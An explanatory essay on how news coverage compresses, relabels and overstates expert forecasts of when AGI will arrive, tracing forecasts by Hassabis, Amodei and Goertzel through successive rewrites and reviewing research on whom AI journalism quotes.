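# How Expert Claims About AGI Timelines Are Amplified and Distorted in the Media

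## What an AGI forecast says and what can be lost in reporting it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters regularly estimate when it will arrive, and people in the field call these estimates timelines. Most readers learn of a timeline from the news rather than from the original talk, essay or survey, and often the article's writer has read only another outlet's article. Reporting can reduce a range of years to a single year, or turn a forecast about one milestone into a forecast about another. Anyone judging the coverage has to check separately whether it matches what the expert said and whether the expert was right.

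### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Experts have never agreed on what would count as AGI, but most definitions separate it from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. In IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, for instance, a machine about as intelligent as an average person would qualify as AGI but not as superintelligence. The singularity is a looser idea, a supposed point at which technological change becomes runaway.

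Writers for a general audience often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "singularity" interchangeably. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast introduced AGI as AI "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is closer to superintelligence. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a running list of predictions from the technology research firm AIMultiple, treats the singularity as another name for AGI. That substitution can move a date by more than a decade. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the singularity, has long predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and the list gives his prediction as 2045. Experts sometimes use both terms together. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, told a conference in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity" and had only a few years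 to prepare for AGI.

Two forecasts can therefore give the same date for different things. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, said in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. He uses the term for an agent that reliably does the full range of cognitive tasks an average person can do; matching the greatest human work in science or art comes later. In October 2026 Hassabis gave a similar date, roughly 2028 or 2029, but his definition of AGI requires the whole cognitive range of the human brain, including original thought.

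Hassabis has proposed a hard test for AGI. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes it as training a system on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity unaided, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, puts the cut-off at 1901 and says the system must produce Einstein's 1905 work, including special relativity. Either Hassabis has described the test both ways or one of the reports has changed it. Under either version, a system could meet Legg's standard in 2028 and still fail Hassabis's for years.

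Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Dilmegani records his 2026 prediction that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of the year. 程 joked about the mismatch, saying that the AGI next door had already arrived the month before, so Hassabis's must be on another timeline.

### A spread of probabilities

An AGI timeline is usually based on a set of probabilities spread over years, but the public may hear only a single number. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster at the start of 2026 gives these chances for the arrival of AGI, on some fixed definition.

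| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| 2031 | 7% | 64% |
| Later, or never | 36% | |

The modal year is the single most likely year. Here it is 2027, assuming that no year after 2031 has a probability above 18%. The forecaster still thinks it 82% likely that AGI will not arrive in 2027, and the chance that it arrives by the end of that year is only 23% (5% + 18%).

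The median date is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. That chance is 48% by the end of 2029, and 2030 adds nine points, so the median falls in 2030 (in March, if the nine points are spread evenly over the year). The earliest plausible date is the soonest the forecaster thinks AGI could arrive, which is 2026, with a 5% chance. The forecast has no average date because part of the last 36% is the chance that AGI never arrives, which has no date to include in an average.

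So the forecaster could truthfully answer "2026", "2027" or "2030" to slightly different questions. A reporter with the table to hand could write any of these headlines:

- "Forecaster puts chance of AGI by end of 2027 at 23%". Accurate.
- "AGI more likely than not by end of 2030, forecaster says". Accurate, since the total by then is 57%. It leaves out the long tail, but any headline has to leave something out.
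- "AGI most likely to arrive in 2027". Defensible word by word, and misleading. Many readers will take "most likely" to mean better than even.
- "AGI could be here this year". True, and misleading without the 5%. "Could" fits a chance of 5% and a chance of 95% equally well.
- "AGI will arrive in 2027, expert warns". False. The forecaster would bet against it at more than four to one.
- "Expert doubts AGI will come before 2030". Misleading in the other direction, because the odds are 52 to 48.
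- "One-in-three chance that AGI never comes, says expert". False. The 36% also covers every date from 2032 onwards.

Reports of a changed forecast leave more room for error. If 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the forecaster scales the remaining 77% up to 100%, which gives 18% to 2028, 14% to 2029, 12% to 2030 and 9% to 2031. This rescaling alone moves the median from 2030 to 2031. A reporter who compared the old modal year, 2027, with the new median would announce a delay of four years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is partly a complaint that newspapers compared an old mode with a new median.

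### The steps a claim passes through

An expert makes a statement, and an outlet publishes the first report of it. Other outlets then reprint (syndicate) or rewrite that report, and people later reuse the claim in lists, columns and slides. Any of these steps can amplify the claim, by bringing it to more people or making it more prominent, or distort it, by changing its content. Amplification and distortion can also occur separately, as when a hundred sites reprint an article word for word, or when a blogger with a dozen readers changes "could" to "will" without amplifying the claim much.

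Hassabis's October forecast went through the whole sequence in about three weeks. He made it in an interview with Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal, as InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) notes, and the Journal's profile was the first report. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, and Kanchwala both quote the words "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". They paraphrase the figure of two to three years and give no probability for it, so their readers cannot tell whether Hassabis meant a median, a most likely period or an early possibility.

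Counted from October 2026, two to three years means October 2028 to October 2029. Headline writers reduced that range to one end or the other. Kanchwala's headline gives the later end, "Within Three Years". 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) gives the earlier end, "as early as 2028", and mentions 2029 only in the text.

The Shanghai outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) published *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and China Youth Online reprinted it with "two to three years" intact in both headline and text. But in the reprint's description field, the kind of text that search engines and link previews often display, AGI may appear "within two years". This wording keeps the hedge but cuts the upper end of the forecast from three years to two.

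程's article, which the portal ifeng carried from the technology outlet QbitAI, has the opposite fault. It keeps the number and opens with a firmer claim, in quotation marks, that AGI will "fully arrive" within two to three years. Hunt, Kanchwala and 24matins have no such quotation. Further down, 程 quotes the same milder words as the others, so the opening line is probably a paraphrase presented as a quotation.

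By 9 November, Dilmegani's list gave the forecast as 2028–2029. Calendar years stay clear for longer than "two to three years", which a reader in 2027 might count from the wrong starting point. The entry also keeps a short definition, AI that matches the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. But it omits the Einstein test, and the list places the forecast alongside Kurzweil's singularity as if both people had answered the same question.

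The Journal's profile compared the new figure with "three to five years" from earlier in 2026. Other outlets used different starting points, and Kanchwala says the exact trajectory is disputed. The June figure below comes from a conversation at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) wrote up for the school.

| Date of statement | Hassabis's estimate | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
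| December 2025 | five to ten years | late 2030 to late 2035 | 24matins |
| January 2026 | about 50% by the end of the decade | 2030 | Dilmegani |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by spring 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | four years, or sooner | by 2030 | Axios |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take one | mid-2029 to mid-2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 | Hunt |

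A writer who starts from Hassabis's December 2025 forecast can report that he cut the wait for AGI by more than half, while one who starts from his May forecast will find a shift of a year or two. The forecasts are not strictly comparable, since only January's includes a numerical probability. Some of the drop also reflects the passage of time. Between June and October, the low end of his stated range fell by a year, from three years to two, but the date it implied moved only about eight months earlier.

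### Faithful reports and correct forecasts

A report of Hassabis's forecast is accurate if it matches what he said, whether or not the reported prediction comes true.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a scorecard of well-known predictions about AI. Its one settled hit is the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini met that standard with 35 points out of 42. The misses include a 2016 claim by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. Hospitals still need thousands of them. Reporters who quoted either prediction accurately did their job, even though only the first came true.

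A misreported forecast can be more accurate than the original. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who had underestimated it most. A newspaper that moved their dates earlier would have misquoted them but, by luck, given its readers a better picture of AI. Company leaders slightly overestimated the pace, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. The AI Forecast Ledger fits that pattern, since three of its four misses are executives' predictions for 2025, though it had settled only five forecasts by September 2026.

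The invented headline "AGI will arrive in 2027" misreports a forecast that gave this an 18% chance, and it would do so even if AGI did arrive that year. If 2027 ended without AGI, the headline would also be false, but the forecaster, who gave that outcome 82%, would not have been wrong. Neither result would show whether 18% was a good estimate. To judge that, someone would have to collect many of the forecaster's predictions and check whether events given an 18% chance happen about 18 times in 100.

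### How far forecasts differ in late 2026

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has separate questions about when a "weakly general" and a "general" AI system will arrive, and counts either only once someone has publicly announced it. The weaker standard includes a fairly simple Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the stricter standard, which requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complex model car, average 90% on a broad set of expert questions and pass a coding test. In mid-2026 the users' median dates were 3 September 2027 for the weaker system and 8 November 2030 for the stricter one. Their median estimate of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28 months. That gap can't simply be added to the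 2027 date, because medians don't add that way and far fewer people answered the question about the gap. Doing so would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI, which is not a forecast anyone made.

Hassabis's forecast of two to three years for a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain ends about a year before the stricter Metaculus date. The range around that date, March 2028 to October 2036, includes his whole window. The Metaculus date readers see also depends on which copy they find. In March 2026 it was September 2032, but Dilmegani's November list still shows 2033. Expert surveys mostly give later dates, and the median forecast on the LEAP expert panel is 2050.

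## Whose forecasts reach the news

Hassabis's October forecast probably spread so widely because he is famous and spoke in phrases short enough for a headline. The Metaculus users had neither advantage, and their forecast was a median, so reporters had no single person to interview about it.

### How reporters choose their sources

Reporters who cover AI often know much less about it than the people they interview, and many have only hours to write. They look for someone who will answer quickly and say something quotable, and a well-known title saves them from explaining why the person matters. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, drew on interviews with UK technology journalists to explain why the same names keep appearing. One journalist told them that once broadcasters find somebody with "a plausible manner", they tend to keep that person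 on for too long. A new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which pushed them back towards subjects that had drawn readers before.

Some of the journalists admitted to copying quotations from other outlets' articles and rewriting the rest. One interview can then supply quotations for many articles, and the later writers have no chance to ask what the speaker meant by AGI.

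Companies make a reporter's work easier. Few universities can match their press offices, and one journalist estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Companies also stage launches and conferences, and their executives appear on podcasts. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. Kahn (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that the remark made headlines, then contrasted it with recent research papers that concluded the opposite. A professor who said the same thing on the same podcast would probably have received less attention, although Nvidia does sell the hardware that AI companies need.

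Alarming forecasts also have an advantage in attracting readers. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology coverage, cites a Guardian writer who reported that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had five times as many readers as its best-case companion. The comparison covers only two articles, but editors see similar figures every day.

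### Who appears in AI news

Researchers have counted who appears in AI news in several ways. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed UK coverage from before ChatGPT. A year later, Brennen and colleagues searched news archives for the names of highly cited academics. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, classified the people in a sample of New York Times articles, and Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2025), in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, did the same for the German press. These studies covered AI news in general or news about chatbots, and none counted AGI forecasts separately, so their figures can't show what share of the timelines in the news comes from executives.

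| Study | Coverage and period | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen, Howard and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, published in 2018 | Content analysis, partly statistical and partly close reading | 33% of unique sources came from industry and 17% from academia |
| Brennen and colleagues | 34 UK and 80 US outlets, September 1980 to September 2019 | Name searches for the 150 most cited academics in each country, then a regression | The 16% of academics with industry ties had 64.8% of the mentions |
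| Barakat | The New York Times, January to March 2024 | Content analysis, partly statistical and partly close reading | 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German newspapers and magazines, November 2022 to April 2024 | Semi-automated content analysis | Scientists and businesspeople appeared almost equally often |

The UK study also found that nearly 60% of articles centred on an industry product, announcement or initiative. Its best-known figure, 33%, is the share of sources that came from industry, but it was misdescribed before any newspaper had printed it. According to the study's press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), a third of articles "were based on industry sources". The two shares can differ widely. If every article quoted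 one executive and two people from outside industry, industry would supply 33% of the sources and appear in 100% of the articles.

In the 2019 study, academics with industry ties had nearly two-thirds of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the scholarly citations. Before adjustment, they averaged about eight times as many news mentions as academics without such ties in the UK, and about 11 times as many in the US. A regression that controlled for career length, field, gender and citations put the ratios at 34.6 and 20.6, with wide uncertainty. More than half of the 300 academics had no mentions. Working for a company may bring a researcher publicity, but companies also hire researchers who are already famous, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. The sample included only people with academic email addresses, so it excluded executives without university posts.

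The table's figures for industry's share, 33% in 2018 and 67% in 2024, are not enough to show that it doubled. Barakat studied one American newspaper for three months and doesn't give the number of articles. A count of everyone quoted also combines people quoted as experts with people quoted because the story is about them. A story about a lawsuit against a company will quote the company whether or not the reporter trusts its opinions on AI. The wording Barakat found is more informative. Articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while one described a professor at Berkeley as an "outside expert".

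The German result is the main exception to industry dominance. But Lüders and colleagues also sorted speakers by what they knew, separating people who can build AI systems from people who study how the systems work and where they fail, and found that builders' knowledge dominated. A newspaper can therefore quote as many scientists as managers and still give readers little independent assessment of the technology. It is less clear whether the balance of sources has changed over a longer period. Preliminary results from *AI experts as sources in Dutch daily newspapers* (2026), a working paper on five newspapers from 1950 to 2024, suggest a shift in the types of expert quoted.

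Rasmus Nielsen, a co-author of the UK studies, drew a broader conclusion in his 2024 essay *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He argued that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about what AI can do, or might do in future, at face value. Besides his own group's work, he cited a Canadian study that found few critical voices in established media and a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. He acknowledged that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI. Nieman Lab republished the essay in 2024 under the headline *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*, which dropped the word "often".

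Some later work gives a less one-sided picture. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found more tension and doubt than the usual complaints about hype suggest. They also found that all three papers treated AI's impact as unavoidable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of large technology companies. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American coverage disproportionately emphasizes cautionary values. These findings about tone are compatible with heavy reliance on industry sources, since a reporter can write a hostile article about AI companies and still take the arrival date of AGI from one of their chief executives.

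### Podcasts, newsletters and specialist outlets

Specialist outlets can assume readers know what a benchmark is, so they can spend their space on the argument. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, thinks most great technology journalism appears in these publications, because general outlets compete for attention and shallow stories are cheaper to produce. Newsletters also let critics of AI publish at length without first persuading an editor.

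Podcasts give forecasters more room to qualify their claims than a 600-word news story does. Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023) is a nearly two-hour interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said that researchers could predict a model's average error on text very precisely but could not predict when a particular ability would emerge. He said that he had been right about some things but that his theoretical pictures had mostly been wrong, and he expected the details of progress to be "a mess".

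A long interview also gives writers more forecasts to choose from. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei discussed when AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". He put the chance that it would happen within ten years at 90%, and later at "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. A writer could accurately quote the near date without its even odds, or the near-certainty without its ten-year limit, and readers would need the full transcript to see what was left out.

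Hosts depend on guests who can go elsewhere, and many hosts admire their guests. Patel introduced the 2023 interview by calling Amodei "hilarious" and praising his "fascinating takes". But a host who knows the subject can ask harder questions than a general reporter would. In 2026 Patel told Amodei that people used the slow spread of AI through the economy as an excuse when the models couldn't do something, and he asked repeatedly why the productivity gains weren't visible from outside.

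### Amodei's forecast of August 2023

In March 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, used the first of these interviews to criticize podcasters in general. He wrote in *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him* that Amodei had predicted AGI in two to three years and that Patel had not pushed back at all. By 2025 Amodei was mostly talking about 2026 or 2027, and Marcus accused him of quietly moving the date, helped by a press that forgot his earlier forecast. His main example was *Hard Fork*, a New York Times podcast whose hosts interviewed Amodei without mentioning the 2023 forecast.

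An interviewer who presents someone's new timeline should also mention that person's earlier prediction. It takes a few minutes to look up, and it lets the audience judge whether the predicted date keeps moving later. But the charge that Amodei's date had moved later depends on a 2023 answer in which he did not use the term AGI.

Patel had asked when something "kind of human level" would arrive. Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold, and chose a model that someone could talk to for an hour or so and find "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought this "could happen in two or three years", unless companies or governments slowed progress for safety reasons. Marcus ended his quotation there. In the next sentences, Amodei warned that such a model might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, and said the picture became "a little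 murky" beyond that point.

The standard in the August 2023 forecast was an hour's conversation, which is much lower than matching people across most or all cognitive tasks. The forecast of 2026 or 2027 in Amodei's 2024 essay was for a much higher standard, AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners. Because the later dates were for a harder milestone, the comparison does not show that a forecast was pushed back. Marcus was also writing five months before the original forecast came due, since two to three years from August 2023 is August 2025 to August 2026.

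He was also wrong about the interviewer. Patel next asked why a system that could pass for an educated person couldn't replace people in the economy. Amodei answered that being better than an average person at every task would not be enough to speed up the work of the best thousand experts, and that businesses take time to fit new tools into their work. But Patel soon referred to "this point in two to three years" as if it were settled.

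Amodei's remarks a few minutes earlier in the transcript weaken the defence of him. He listed several higher thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and AI that could match the average person's economic productivity. He said they would have different dates, but he suspected that "they will all come within a few years". A listener therefore had grounds for thinking that he expected AGI soon. He also answered a question about human-level AI with an easier test, and said only that AI "could" meet it, which is hard to prove wrong without a probability. He did give odds in the same interview for the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks, saying the chance of reaching it in two or three years might be 50-50.

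When the two men met again in early 2026, Patel, who had asked for the forecast, told Amodei that it had been right. He added that he felt "unsatisfied", because he had expected a system like that to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei said he didn't believe that "we're basically at AGI", so the different prediction that Marcus had attributed to him had not come true by then.

Patel changed the forecast slightly as he praised it. The transcript puts his version in quotation marks, with Amodei saying "We should expect" such systems in three years. In 2023 Amodei had said this "could happen" in two or three years. Patel dropped the hedge without any headline writer's involvement, while speaking to Amodei, the only other person in the original conversation.

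### Prominence and accuracy

The best-known evidence suggests that journalists don't choose the best forecasters. If they did, their reliance on a few names would do little harm. The evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports on a study that ran from the 1980s to 2003. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and asked them about matters such as elections, wars and growth rates. A typical question asked for the probabilities that something would stay about the same, increase or decrease. Tetlock compared tens of thousands of these estimates with what happened.

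Tetlock scored the experts on how closely their probabilities matched the frequency of events, and on whether they gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't. On average they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that current trends would continue. Experts whom the media sought out tended to be more overconfident and less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock attributed this to differences in how experts think. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, tell clear and confident stories that suit broadcasters. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and keep qualifying their answers, are less interesting guests but forecast more accurately.

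This is a correlation within one group of commentators, and it doesn't show that any particular famous person forecasts badly. It may also apply poorly to AI. Tetlock's experts mostly couldn't influence the events they forecast, whereas the head of an AI company can decide how much to spend on a model and when to release it. Tetlock's experts also answered many questions with clear results. AGI is a single event with disputed definitions, so nobody can yet score a forecaster's record on it in the same way.

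Amodei is hard to classify as either a hedgehog or a fox. He told Patel in 2026 that he still held the hypothesis he had written down in 2017, that computing power, data and a few other ingredients matter far more than clever techniques. That is close to a hedgehog's one big idea, but he qualifies it as a fox would. He also said that progress had gone roughly as he expected. In Todd's comparison of forecasts, too, company leaders came closer than superforecasters. The comparison covered only eighteen months, and anyone who always predicts fast progress will look accurate during a period of fast progress. Still, it is more direct evidence about AI than Tetlock's study.

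### Interested sources and inside evidence

Executives who predict AGI usually have money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard such claims as marketing, and noted that the predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. A forecast of AGI within three years gives investors a reason to fund a company that has yet to make a profit. It can also attract staff and persuade governments that the company is too important to ignore.

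Motive alone doesn't show that a forecast is insincere, but a company's spending is a partial check on whether it believes the forecast. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic, if it expected a country of geniuses within a few years, was not buying as much computing power as it could. Amodei answered that he was much less sure when the revenue would arrive than when the technology would. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing in expectation of $1 trillion in revenue and earned $800 billion, he said, it would go bankrupt. A company that believed its own forecast could reason this way. His answer also means that the most confident dates in the news are for the arrival of the technology, on which he was not prepared to risk the whole company.

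The same scrutiny applies to people outside the companies. Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters who quote warnings of AI catastrophe rarely mention the donors and movements behind the organisations issuing them. She notes that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is making the prediction and who funds their work. Critics of AI also have something at stake, even if it is only their reputations. Marcus included himself when he listed the sceptics The New York Times ought to consult. University experts may not be neutral either, since Brennen and colleagues found that many of the most visible professors also work for technology companies.

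Defenders of executives usually reply that executives know things outsiders don't, because they see models before release and see which research methods have started to work. Amodei made this argument when Patel raised a 2025 study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were "really unambiguous" because the company could see them in its new models every few months. He estimated that coding tools were speeding up the work by 15–20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel objected that the programmers in the study had also been sure of their gains, and that no laboratory had turned its better tools into a lasting lead. Amodei thought a lead was only starting to grow, since a 5% gain had been too small to matter.

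Insiders' evidence deserves more weight for some forecasts than for others. A laboratory's staff may well know what next year's model will do, because they are testing parts of it. They have less of an advantage in predicting when businesses will reorganise around AI, and Amodei said he was less certain about that. He also holds that error rates are predictable but specific abilities aren't, so private evidence doesn't settle when a broad milestone such as AGI will arrive. Readers cannot inspect the evidence and can only judge the speaker.

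Narrow forecasts with dates are easier to check. In 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and in 2026 he told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and some other places. Marcus had responded to the forecast by pointing to Anthropic's many vacancies for software engineers. Amodei complained that people thought he meant companies would no longer need 90% of their engineers. Anthropic could use Claude to write nearly all its code and still hire people to decide what the code should do.

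## How a talk or an essay becomes a headline

Readers can check a quotation from one of Patel's interviews against the transcript. A conference talk is harder to check, and few people will read a long essay to find the one sentence a news article took from it. Some will see only the headline, and at many outlets an editor writes the headline, not the reporter.

### Ben Goertzel in Panama

On 1 March 2024 Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term AGI, gave the closing remarks at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City. Live Science published the fullest account, under the headline *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*. Goertzel told the audience that nobody had "a solid knowledge of when we're going to get there", but he thought it "quite plausible" that human-level AGI would arrive within "let's say, the next three to eight years",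 or between March 2027 and March 2032. He thought 2029 or 2030 most likely and 2027 possible. He also said that he "could be wrong" and that AGI might need a "quantum computer with a million qubits or something".

Goertzel said a "radically superhuman" AGI could follow within a few years of a human-level one, because a machine that could examine its own mind could build a smarter machine, which could then build an even smarter one. He allowed that an AGI might hold back its own development out of caution. He gave no date for superintelligence, but adding a few years to 2029 or 2030 gives the early 2030s.

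Al-Sibai covered the talk for the technology site Futurism in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*. The National Pulse, an American political site, then went further with the headline *Artificial Superintelligence Expected by 2027*.

| Article | Date in the headline | Milestone in the headline | Strength of the headline | Dates in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
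| Live Science | 2027 | Singularity, with "super intelligence" | "may come" | AGI likeliest in 2029 or 2030, possible in 2027 |
| Al-Sibai | 2027 | Superintelligence | "could arrive" | "Human-level or superhuman AI" likeliest in 2029 or 2030, with a chance of 2027 |
| The National Pulse | 2027 | Superintelligence | "expected" | As early as 2027, "rather than" 2029 or 2030 |

All three headlines use Goertzel's earliest date for AGI as the date for superintelligence. For that to come true, AGI would have to arrive at the start of his range and then improve itself into superintelligence within months. He gave no probabilities, but if he saw a 10% chance of AGI in 2027 and, if it came, a 20% chance of superintelligence before the end of that year, the chance of what the headlines describe would be 2%.

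The articles are better than their headlines, though the difference shrinks with each rewrite. Live Science printed nearly all of Goertzel's doubts. It also told readers that the arrival of AGI "is known as the 'singularity'", which probably explains how that word got into the headline. Al-Sibai kept the most likely years and the remark that nobody had solid knowledge, but gave human-level and superhuman AI the same date.

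The National Pulse seems to have worked from Al-Sibai's article, since it repeats the pairing of "human-level or superhuman" AI and several other details in the same order. Its writer presented Goertzel's range of dates as a change of mind, with 2027 replacing a "previously predicted" 2029 or 2030. The writer also attributed Al-Sibai's own caveat to Goertzel, saying he "acknowledged" that even a superhuman AI would not have a mind like ours. Neither article mentions Goertzel's actual admission that he could be wrong.

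A headline has room for the full range. Koetsier used Goertzel's answer in an interview as his title, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. Goertzel had already given this forecast in that interview before the Panama summit, along with a definition that the news reports lack. He was talking about machines with the intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day", a higher standard than Legg's average person.

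The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), a post on a sceptics' society blog, repeated the error six days after the talk and described Goertzel's software in the same words as Live Science. It said that Goertzel expected a superintelligent AGI within three to eight years, called this far too optimistic and suggested 20 to 30 years for AGI. Part of the disagreement was therefore with a forecast Goertzel had not made, although even 20 years is well outside the range he did give.

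The post is more useful on Goertzel's evidence. He had based his dates on Kurzweil's models, which put AGI in 2029, on the recent progress of large language models, and on his own work on OpenCog Hyperon, a system meant to combine many kinds of AI. The NESS writer objected that the first two are the same argument, that fast growth will continue, and pointed out that airliners have not become faster in 50 years. That leaves OpenCog Hyperon, so the forecast is partly a prediction that Goertzel's own project will succeed.

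Live Science mentioned the software. Al-Sibai and The National Pulse did not, although both identified Goertzel as the founder of SingularityNET, an AI organisation that also runs the Beneficial AGI Summit. The SingularityNET Foundation lists itself as organiser of the 2025 summit, and the 2024 agenda advertised "breaking news" and "innovative product unveilings". None of this makes the dates wrong, but a reader who learns only that a "top scientist" made a prediction will think it more detached than it was.

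### Amodei's essay and the year 2026

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good that AI might do. Only one sentence is about when powerful AI would arrive. "I think it could come as early as 2026," he wrote, adding that it could also take much longer. For the rest of the essay, he assumed it would arrive "reasonably soon" and focused on the five to ten years after that. He also warned that everything he was saying "could very easily be wrong".

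Amodei used "it" to mean "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI, which he finds imprecise and too burdened by science-fiction associations. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone on tasks for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is much more than matching people at most cognitive tasks. But Amodei rejected what he called "the Singularity", the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time no matter how intelligent the system is.

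Bloomberg then asked Amodei about the date. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said 2026 was the earliest date for powerful AI, not necessarily the most likely one. He could imagine progress stalling for 100 years, but he "would certainly bet in favor of this decade". The end of the decade is therefore the closest thing to an expectation in these remarks, and PYMNTS put it in its headline.

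The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* did equally well by adding in its full headline that AGI "could take much longer", so even someone who read nothing else would see both halves of Amodei's sentence. The article also mentioned that Anthropic was looking for investors at the time.

Other writers kept the year but changed the claims attached to it. According to Marketing AI Institute's *Anthropic CEO Makes Radical New AI Predictions*, Amodei "confidently predicts" a future that could begin in 2026 and in which AI cures all diseases. Amodei had written about defeating most diseases, if everything went right. Fast Company (2024) kept "as early as 2026" but renamed the milestone superintelligence. That is a defensible reading of his definition, arguably better than The Decoder's "AGI", but readers might think he used the word himself.

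By May 2025 the sentence had become a list entry in Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, an earlier version of the AIMultiple list, which said that Amodei "expects singularity by 2026". The entry turned his earliest date into an expected date, dropped "much longer", and had him predicting what he had argued against. That September, *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (intuitivefred888, 2025), a blog's reprint of a Popular Mechanics article, said that Anthropic's chief "thinks we're right on the threshold" of the singularity. Amodei still avoids the word. In the summer of 2026, when Altman and Elon Musk were both announcing that the singularity had begun, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) noted that Amodei preferred "the AI exponential".

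Dilmegani had some excuse for "expects", because Anthropic had made the same change two months earlier. In March 2025 the company sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In the formal submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and referred readers to the essay for more. But on the web page announcing the submission, Anthropic introduced the forecast with "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes" and said "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei did not write that in the essay, and the company's version was more confident than his and put the date slightly later. A reporter who quoted the web page would have given Anthropic's position accurately but misreported the essay.

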